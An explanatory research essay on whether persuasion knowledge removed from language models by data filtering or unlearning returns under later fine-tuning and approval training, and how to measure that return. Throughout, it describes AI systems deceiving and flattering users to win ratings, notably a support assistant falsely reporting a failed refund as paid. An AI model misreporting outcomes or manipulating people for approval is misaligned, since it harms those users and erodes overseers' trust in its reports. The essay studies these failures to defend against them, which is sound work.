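# Whether removed persuasion knowledge returns when a language model is trained further

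## Removing persuasion knowledge and why later training can restore it

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing. Some of that writing is about how people influence one another, such as sales manuals, studies of propaganda, behavioural economics textbooks and negotiation guides. Persuasion knowledge is what a model has learned, from this material and the rest of its training data, about how people are influenced, including techniques, biases and signs of vulnerability. Much of it is useful. For example, a leaflet that gets patients to finish their antibiotics relies on it. It can also be used to manipulate people, which means influencing them by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons.

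Developers can try to keep persuasion knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to remove knowledge it already has by unlearning. Commercial models usually then go through more training, some of which rewards answers people like, and removed knowledge can return during this training. Most of the evidence on how it returns comes from biology, medicine and invented facts, so the implications for persuasion have to be inferred.

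### From raw text to approval training

A language model is first pretrained. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token more likely. Most of the model's knowledge about people comes from this stage. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a sales pitch equally well, but it is a poor assistant.

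OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model responds to prompts, the developer's system scores the responses, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's scores cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

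Approval training is further training that rewards answers people rate highly, directly or through a model of their ratings. Those people are the raters, whether a company pays them to compare answers or they are customers pressing a thumbs-up button. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps. Raters judge a sample of the model's answers. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights θ to maximise the average of

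r(x) + λ(θ, x)

over the answers x that the language model itself writes. Here r(x) is the reward model's score and λ is a correction, such as a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The score r measures what raters approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. And because x comes from the model, an answer it never writes never earns a score.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant whether her refund has gone through. It has failed, but only the assistant can see the error message. She will press thumbs-down if the assistant reports the failure and thumbs-up if it says the money is on its way, since she won't find out until next week. If the assistant writes the false reassurance even occasionally, approval training will make it more common, although nobody at the shop asked for that. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs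 for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw a booking assistant learn similar behavior from simulated users.

Telling the lie itself takes almost no knowledge of psychology. A model would use persuasion knowledge to lie more skilfully, such as by noticing which customers sound too trusting to check, finding the tone that ends the conversation, or hinting that the refund was hardly worth pursuing. Removing that knowledge would therefore probably take away the more skilful versions of the behaviour first, and might leave the simple lie intact.

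### The case for removal

Many of the errors raters make are predictable, and a model is rewarded every time it exploits one. Random errors would matter less because they roughly cancel over many ratings. Casper and colleagues describe raters who give more credit to answers that sound confident, who cannot see everything the model did, and who lack time or take too little care. Extra time does not always help, since they also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

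Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is a familiar example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning amplifies it. The paper cautions that earlier evidence is mostly observational and rarely separates the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. Something similar happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, alongside other changes, and the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

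The reason for removing persuasion knowledge is that a model that knows less about how people are swayed should have fewer ways to exploit such errors. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made a more drastic version of this proposal before ChatGPT existed. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they urged AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that do not model people at all, including their preferences, approval and thinking. They imagine asking an advanced system to design a city's transit network and then judging the result by inspection. A design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design if the system knows nothing about its judges, but a system that has learned what people approve of may have fitted the design to them. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests, whose score becomes a weaker sign of knowledge of the material as it rises. An audit has to be independent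 of what it audits, and OpenAI's was not entirely independent because its pre-release trials with users drew partly on thumbs data, the kind of signal that training had just begun to reward.

Their second argument is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," so a small bug could make a system with a good model of people use that model against them.

Kumar and Garrabrant grant that avoiding models of humans is hard, because many useful tasks involve people and are difficult to specify well without modelling them. They suggest that an AI trained in a generated virtual world would be much less likely to acquire such models than one trained on human text and video. Language models are all trained on human text, so the current proposal is narrower and would remove only the text about human weaknesses. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany (2025),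 a law professor, wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training sets, including topics such as framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring. Skladany argues that checking a dataset beforehand is simpler than anticipating every way round a model's output controls, but allows that specialised medical or educational systems might need exceptions.

Removing knowledge from a model could make it worse. Two research teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They speculated that a model must understand bad behaviour to resist it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who had good results from filtering weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that this explanation holds for tendencies such as toxicity but not for precise knowledge found in a small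 share of documents. Persuasion does not fit neatly into either category. The definition of loss aversion is precise and appears in identifiable texts, but the manner that calms an angry customer appears in novels, emails and forum threads everywhere. A model may also be able to deceive but seldom do so. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), models that readily lied when instructed to did not necessarily lie when they had only an incentive to.

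### What filtering and unlearning do

Filtering means leaving chosen text out of the data before a model is trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues searched each document for words from a list of biological terms and, in one version, used a small classifier to check documents with two or more matches. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering always makes some errors. *DETER* (2026), a study of keeping medical knowledge out of models, notes that a model can still learn from documents the classifier misses, and that removing wrongly flagged documents also removes useful content. A filter for persuasion would probably make more errors of both kinds, because so much ordinary writing contains some persuasion.

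Unlearning changes a model that already has the knowledge until the knowledge no longer shows. The developer assembles a forget set of examples whose influence should be removed and a retain set of examples whose influence should stay, then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve it for methods that make the changed model indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a never-taught model, one trained from scratch without the forget set. Most published methods only make certain outputs less likely, disrupt the model's internal processing of a topic, or train it to say it doesn't know. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the underlying reason, which is that nobody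 can locate a fact in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database.

Knowledge can therefore be absent from a model or only suppressed in it, and the two may look the same from outside. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) offers a test to distinguish them. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a developer removes the fact. If the removal was complete, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the true date were 1949 and everything else were the same. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other, must be zero. A model that has only learned to avoid the question fails the test because its weights still encode the date.

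Further training can quickly restore knowledge that was only suppressed, while a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it afresh. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. In *DETER*, however, a filtered model of about a billion parameters predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only 0.10 million tokens of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist biology questions, while *DETER* measured prediction of general medical writing, and persuasion knowledge might follow either pattern.

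### Four routes of return

Further training is the most direct way for removed knowledge to return. This is called relearning, and it can happen when the new data covers the removed subject, even if the data looks harmless. For example, the shop might fine-tune its assistant on transcripts from its best human agents, who are good at soothing people. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless persuasion data reliably made a model more likely to persuade without being asked, including on harmful topics. No knowledge had been removed from that model beforehand, so the result shows how easily the tendency grows, but not how quickly removed knowledge returns.

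Removed knowledge can also return through context, because a model can use what it reads in a prompt, a conversation or a retrieved document without any change to its weights. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning cannot control what a model does in use, because anyone can supply the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that their filtered models could use biological information provided in context. A retrieved handbook on handling complaints would be enough to give the support assistant back the removed knowledge.

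Re-derivation means working out removed knowledge from knowledge that was kept. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still retain the fact that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses just by observing how people communicate, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about their designers. Persuasion knowledge seems easier to re-derive than virology, because a corpus without a single psychology paper still contains millions of arguments, apologies and sales, often with their outcomes.

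The remaining route is reward, which requires none of the removed material. Ratings contain information about what sways raters. An assistant trained on no text about reassurance may still produce a comforting falsehood by chance, receive a better score for it and produce more. Removal helps only by making the first instance rarer. The routes can also combine. O'Brien and colleagues found that no defence they tested, including filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved text. A shop that ran approval training with its complaints handbook in the prompt would supply both context and reward.

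### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have removed persuasion knowledge from a model and then trained that model on raters' approval. A fairly simple study could take two models that differ only in the removal, train both on the same raters' approval, and compare how soon each starts to manipulate and how severe the manipulation becomes.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It used two 32-billion-parameter models that affirmed a user's false belief when instructed to please, but answered the same question correctly when asked neutrally. The forget set consisted of cases where a model's answer changed in this way. Training each model to recognize the pressure and still give its honest answer reduced the rate of deception on new questions from 50.4% to 2.5% in one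 model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers then reversed most of this effect. By an automatic count, deception rose from 6.8% to 78.6% in the first model and from 2.9% to 59.3% in the second. The same kind of fine-tuning was much less effective at teaching the original models to give in on questions where they had resisted the pressure, which suggests that it revived an old behaviour more than it taught a new one. A hundred steps of fine-tuning on honest answers to related questions restored little of the deception in the versions trained this way.

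Tang and Khanna's experiment falls short of the direct test in two ways. They removed a behaviour and deliberately left the models' knowledge alone, and they restored the behaviour by training the models to imitate deceptive answers they had selected, with no rater involved. O'Brien and colleagues did remove knowledge, but from models that had had neither instruction tuning nor approval training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for changing the beliefs of another model, which acted as a juror in historical criminal trials, and the number of fabricated claims more than quadrupled. Nothing had been removed from those models beforehand, and the reward was for a change of belief, which is close to approval but not the same.

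The case therefore has to combine findings about removal, nearly all of which concern subjects other than persuasion, with findings about reward in models whose persuasion knowledge was intact. The link between them is weak in at least two ways. Persuasion is spread more thinly through human writing than biology is, so removal probably works less well than the biology results suggest. But a rating carries far less information than a page of text on the missing subject, so approval training may restore knowledge more slowly than the fine-tuning in these experiments did. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

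## Deciding what to remove and how to measure its return

A developer who wants a model to manipulate people less could try to remove facts about persuasion, the skill of persuading, or the tendency to manipulate. Persuasion knowledge covers the facts and the skill. The three have different origins in training, so a method that removes one may leave the others, and each needs its own test.

### Facts, skill and tendency

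Facts about persuasion are things a textbook would state, such as that most people dislike losing £10 more than they enjoy gaining £10. Much of the text that teaches these facts is easy to find, because it is in psychology papers, marketing courses and popular science books and uses terms like "loss aversion" that seldom appear elsewhere. A search for those terms would still miss a sales blog that explains the same idea in everyday words, and it would also catch a lot of consumer advice that describes persuasion tricks to warn people about them.

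Skill is the ability to persuade a particular person in a particular conversation. The shop's support assistant has it if it can read an angry complaint and write a reply that gets the customer to keep her subscription. Many good salespeople have this skill without having heard of loss aversion. So much ordinary writing teaches it that a developer who removed all of that writing would have little left to train on.

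The tendency to manipulate is how readily a model manipulates people without being asked, as when the assistant tells a customer that her failed refund is on its way. There may be no source text to remove, because rewards given after pretraining can produce this behaviour. Pretraining probably contributes too, since a model trained on many transcripts of staff putting customers off with false assurances may start out more inclined to do the same. But nobody labels those transcripts as manipulation, and most of them look like ordinary customer service.

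### What makes language models persuasive

The largest experiments so far suggest that language models mostly don't owe their persuasiveness to textbook facts about persuasion, which makes filtering out those facts less promising. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. For each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

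Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. They fine-tuned two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which added only 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be chance. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 in the open models. In commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points on a baseline of 9.8.

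Selecting with the reward model made the replies more persuasive without changing the language model's weights, because the language model could already write such replies. Approval training also favours some of a model's own replies over others, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

A smaller study found nearly the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read short texts on divisive issues. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones, added almost nothing. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. In the smaller study, participants read texts rather than having conversations, and the comparison model had just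 been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have made it easy to improve on. GPT-4's texts also did no better than a neutral text in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the results of larger studies.

Prompts made a clear difference in the UK experiments. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some prompts based on psychological theory did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic style of conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps. Personalisation added about 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, even when the researchers trained models on participants' attitudes, reasons and demographics. Elsewhere the evidence on personalisation is mixed. In *Prosocial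 Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested charity appeals, personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while messages personalised to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse.

The number of fact-checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. However, the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because instructing a model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims without significantly increasing persuasion.

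Two studies from 2026 support the finding about claims. In the first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters and found the AI 4.6 points more persuasive. When they limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This is a correlation, since limiting the AI's speed and length changes more than the number of claims it makes.

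Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, come closer to showing cause, because they tested persuasion with the facts removed. They recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the instructions barred evidence and reasoned argument. An AI told to inform people without trying to persuade them was as effective as the standard version. Shorter replies contained a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of effect, which complicates the claim-counting account, since a few relevant facts may do as much as a long list. However, the experiment could detect only large differences, and it dealt with false beliefs, where most of the good evidence supports the AI's position.

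Getting people to act seems to be different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions under their own names. The prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight prompts, the one to give information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt based on implementation intentions, a technique that gets people to plan how they will act, raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

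### What would be left to filter

If persuasion depends largely on presenting facts, it draws on the model's general knowledge, such as what a railway costs, how often a vaccine causes side effects or what a shop's refund policy allows. A developer cannot filter that out and still have a useful model. Removing every psychology paper would not affect the most effective method these experiments found for changing political opinions.

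This leaves a smaller body of text to filter, about techniques, biases and vulnerability. In the petition experiment, the information prompt achieved about two thirds of the effect of the combined prompt, so as a rough estimate, a model that had lost every other technique might still get about two thirds of the signatures. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the model that received the information prompt still had the other techniques and may have used some of them.

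Political argument may also be a poor guide to manipulation. In the UK experiments, the personalised models received information about people's politics and demographics, but not about who was lonely, in debt or easily confused. Such information, and knowing how to use it, probably matters more to someone selling a bad loan than to someone arguing about rail fares. The case for a persuasion filter is therefore strongest for text about vulnerability, although these experiments do not test it.

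### Precise knowledge and diffuse tendencies

A filter that works for biology may not work for persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between precise knowledge and tendencies, which suggests why. A model cannot supply a specialised fact that was missing from its training data, but it can still put together an insult from ordinary words when the worst examples of abuse have been removed. O'Brien and colleagues present the distinction as speculation, and they filtered only for biology.

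The evidence on tendencies comes from the two teams whose filtered models were sometimes easier to trick. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) scored web text on five levels of risk and rewrote some of the harmful material to explain why it was harmful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing examples of bad behaviour could still elicit that behaviour.

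In a more controlled experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, then added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, in steps from 0 to 25% of the total. Without intervention, models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, but their toxicity was also easier to suppress. The researchers suppressed it with activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none. This benefit held only up to a certain proportion of 4chan text, and the researchers call 25% deliberately excessive.

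Their explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has independent internal directions, so some concepts overlap. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length one, they define its entanglement as

E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

A concept's entanglement is 0 when its direction is at right angles to every other concept's and 1 when it coincides with another's. In a toy network, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. A concept that is rare in a model's training data is therefore hard to adjust without disturbing something unrelated. If manipulation behaves like toxicity, filtering it out of the training data could leave a model that entangles manipulation with other concepts, which would make later training against manipulation less precise.

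The hypothesis suggests that filtering is likely to work for textbook facts about persuasion but unlikely to work for the tendency to manipulate. Persuasive skill is a capability, like the biology, but it is probably too imprecise and too widely spread in the training data for filtering to work well.

### Failing to recognise manipulation

A model that knows little about manipulation may also be bad at spotting it. In the 4chan experiment, models got steadily better at telling toxic text from harmless text as the share of toxic text in their training data rose. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text weakened this ability.

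Suppose a retired man pastes an email into a chatbot and asks whether it is from his bank. The email tells him to act within the hour and to keep the matter from his family. Someone who knows how fraud works will recognise both instructions as signs of a scam. A model that has never learned why fraudsters demand speed and secrecy might check the spelling, find nothing wrong and tell him to do what the email says.

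The same weakness could undermine a developer's own safeguards. Developers often use one language model to screen or score another's replies, and a screening model with the same gap would let manipulative replies through to be rewarded. All of this is inferred from toxicity and might not hold for persuasion. Even for toxicity and other harmful material, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes evidence that including it in pretraining data sometimes improves a system's later safety and sometimes worsens it.

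A developer could limit the damage by screening replies with a separate model that has kept its persuasion knowledge. The developer could also use the rewriting method from *Safety Pretraining* to keep descriptions of manipulative techniques alongside explanations of the harm they do, although a model that learns to recognise a technique from such a passage may also learn to use it. Either way, the developer should test how well the model tells honest messages from manipulative ones before and after removal, since a general knowledge test could easily miss a loss of that ability.

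### The recovery fraction

Suppose a developer has removed some persuasion knowledge and then trained the model further. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost performance that has come back:

recovery fraction = (score after retraining − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

If a model scored 60% on a test originally, 30% after removal and 54% after retraining, it lost 30 points and regained 24 of them. The recovery fraction is 24/30, or 80%.

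The recovery fraction makes it possible to compare tests with different scales, but it becomes unstable when removal had little effect. If removal lowered the score only from 60% to 57%, a chance variation of two points in the score after retraining would change the fraction by 67 percentage points. The fraction also doesn't measure how much retraining was needed. Regaining 80% after ten steps of fine-tuning is very different from regaining 80% after ten thousand, so reports should always state the amount and type of retraining alongside the fraction.

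A high recovery fraction could mean that the knowledge was still in the model or that the retraining data taught it again. To distinguish the two, the comparison needs a never-taught model that goes through the same retraining. Suppose the model whose knowledge was removed rises from 30% to 54%. If the never-taught model rises from 30% to 36%, ordinary learning would account for about 6 of the 24 points regained, and the remaining 18 suggest that the removal left something behind. If the never-taught model also reaches 54%, there is no sign of leftover knowledge. The deployed model is equally knowledgeable in both cases, but the developer learns whether a better removal method would have helped.

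The never-taught model also provides a baseline score for a model without the knowledge. Some unlearning methods damage a model so badly that it scores below this baseline, for example 20% when the never-taught model scores 30%. The first ten points of apparent recovery would then only be repair of that damage.

Training a never-taught model is expensive because it means repeating pretraining. A successfully filtered model is more or less a never-taught model already, so the comparison matters most for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models with the same design and amount of training, and they suggest using them to test unlearning methods. A developer could build a similar pair for textbook facts about persuasion. For persuasive skill, the best available comparison would be a model that has been taught less, because any training set of human writing includes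 people trying to persuade each other.

### What the tests measure

The recovery fraction is only as reliable as the score used to calculate it. A quiz is enough for measuring factual knowledge, provided the questions really test it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option biology quiz, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A quiz on loss aversion and anchoring would need the same filtering, or a model could appear to recover knowledge when it had only become better at taking tests.

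Measuring persuasive skill requires trials with people. A typical trial instructs the model to persuade participants in conversation and records how far their opinions move. This measures skill only if the model attempts to persuade, which is not guaranteed. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model already altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused an instruction to be more persuasive. They had to train away that refusal before they could measure the model's skill. A low score after removal could likewise mean that the model had become less likely to attempt persuasion, with its skill intact.

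Human trials are also expensive, because detecting small differences takes many participants. Costello and colleagues had roughly 130 people in most of their conditions and 333 in the standard one, and could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point change would take about 40 times as many people. Removal might well change persuasion by only a point or two, in which case a recovery fraction calculated from a small trial would be mostly noise.

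A trial also does not distinguish good persuasion from bad. Telling the AI only to inform people reduced conspiracy beliefs as much as telling it to persuade them, so a model that scored lower after removal might just have become worse at explaining. Fact-checking the model's claims helps to separate the good from the bad. Another check is to tell participants in advance what the AI is trying to do, which should weaken influence that depends on concealment. Costello and colleagues did this and found no detectable loss of effect, as one would hope with honest argument.

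Paid trials create conversations that might never happen otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an everyday chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. The stealth chatbot mainly lacked opportunity, since basic income never came up for 40% of the people assigned to it. This is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but less so about the support assistant, whose customers bring up their refunds themselves.

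The length of the trial matters too. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People usually rate a response within minutes, so approval training can reward influence that mostly wears off within a year.

Willingness tests measure a model's tendency to manipulate by putting it in situations where manipulation would be useful, without telling it to manipulate, and counting how often it does. For example, a developer could give the assistant a hundred failed refunds to handle and record how many customers it misled. It also helps to run the same cases with an instruction to mislead, because the gap between the two results shows how much more the model can mislead than it normally does. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, includes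 prompts that would allow a similar comparison. One asks only for the assistant's next reply, and another asks for a reply that will convince the user. *Emergent Persuasion* found that harmless fine-tuning on persuasive text can make a model manipulate more often without instruction, so a developer should repeat the test after every round of training.

A simulated rater, which may be a language model playing a customer or a reward model trained on real responses, can score far more replies than a company could afford to show to people. Its scores measure how well a reply does with the simulation, so they have to be checked against humans. The UK experiments provide such a check. Choosing the replies with the highest predicted effect moved people's opinions when the replies came from open models, but in the second of the three experiments it made no difference for commercial models. Hackenburg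 and colleagues think the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter.

A simulated rater can also have information that a real rater lacks. In the debating experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. A language model acting as a rater might catch errors that these people missed and rate the reply lower, so it would underestimate how strongly real ratings reward falsehood. To simulate the refund customer accurately, the developer has to hide the error message from the simulation as well.

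The recovery fraction can be a poor measure of whether a tendency has returned. Suppose an assistant originally misled 2% of customers whose refunds had failed, then 1% after removal and 40% after approval training. The formula gives a recovery of 3,900%, because approval training taught the model to do something it rarely did before. In that case it is better to report the three rates, along with the rate for an otherwise identical assistant that had the same approval training but no removal. If that assistant also misleads 40% of these customers, the removal did not reduce how often they were misled after approval training.

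## Unlearning a trained model, and how fine-tuning undoes it

A developer whose model already has unwanted persuasion knowledge can try unlearning, which costs far less than filtering the data and training a new model. In most unlearning methods, the developer defines a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as the developer wants, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. Right after unlearning, the model usually does badly on the forget set and fairly well on everything else. But a little fine-tuning often brings most of the knowledge back, even when the new data doesn't contain it.

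### Three unlearning methods

Ordinary training on a text x reduces −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives to that text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the forget set. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, its loss is

L = average of log π(x) over the forget set,

so every step makes the forget texts less likely. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to forget how false urgency works, and the forget set contains passages explaining why "only two left" makes people buy. After enough steps, the model will no longer produce these passages.

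The trouble is that the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The loss can go on falling long after the passages have disappeared, and the steps that lower it damage the rest of the model. Developers therefore usually add a retain term:

L = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set).

At each step, the algorithm takes some examples from both sets, calculates the ordinary loss on each set, and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. This version is called gradient difference. A smaller α causes more forgetting but also more damage.

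Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens its own push as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are π₀(x):

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x))).

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how fast the push fades. At the start the two models are identical, so NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, once a passage has fallen to a ninth of its original probability, the push is a fifth as strong, and it keeps fading towards zero. NPO is adapted from a kind of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones.

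Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model instead of its output. As a text passes through the network, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, which the later layers use. RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c, and trains a few layers to minimise

L = average over the forget set of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the hidden state of token t and the sum runs over the tokens in a text. Every token in a passage about false urgency ends up near the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with nothing to work on. A retain term keeps the hidden states of other text close to their original values.

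These losses reward a change in the model's outputs or hidden states on the forget examples, without comparing the model to one that was never taught the knowledge. The easiest change may leave the knowledge in place. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (Sondej et al., 2025), unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also made the model unlearn "The capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly. The unlearning seemed mainly to have damaged the model's understanding of the word "capital". If so, fine-tuning on Italian geography might be enough to restore the fact about Paris.

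### Relearning without the answers

The most informative relearning experiments use fine-tuning data that leaves the answer out, so that the model can't simply learn it again.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on loosely related data could restore what a model had unlearned. One test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of these authors, then fine-tuned it on material that never mentioned one chosen book by each. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover. In another test, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books answered "Emily" to a question about Hermione Granger. Fine-tuning on excerpts that left out every sentence with her name restored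 the right answer. They also tested unlearning of hazardous biology. In one example, a judge model's score for an answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning, then returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two public articles.

Related text may still contain hints, though. Deeb and Roger limited this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They made a model unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Any accuracy above chance must have come from knowledge that survived the unlearning. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model that had gone through the same retraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong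 answers, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities.

The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, which slightly overstates the recovery because guessing alone would get a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model 25%, recovering to 88% of the original score would mean scoring about 62%. The recovery fraction, or the share of lost accuracy regained, would then be 81%.

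Deeb and Roger also tried stronger unlearning, but it did not help much. Even when RMU had badly damaged the model's other knowledge, retraining recovered most of the forgotten facts. The one exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning them. These mostly stayed forgotten under two of the three methods. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so tests on TOFU may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge, which includes nearly everything a model knows about persuasion.

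Deeb and Roger's test would suit some textbook facts about persuasion, but not persuasive skill. They point out that it's hard to divide a skill such as coding into parts that can't be inferred from each other, and the same is surely true of calming an angry customer.

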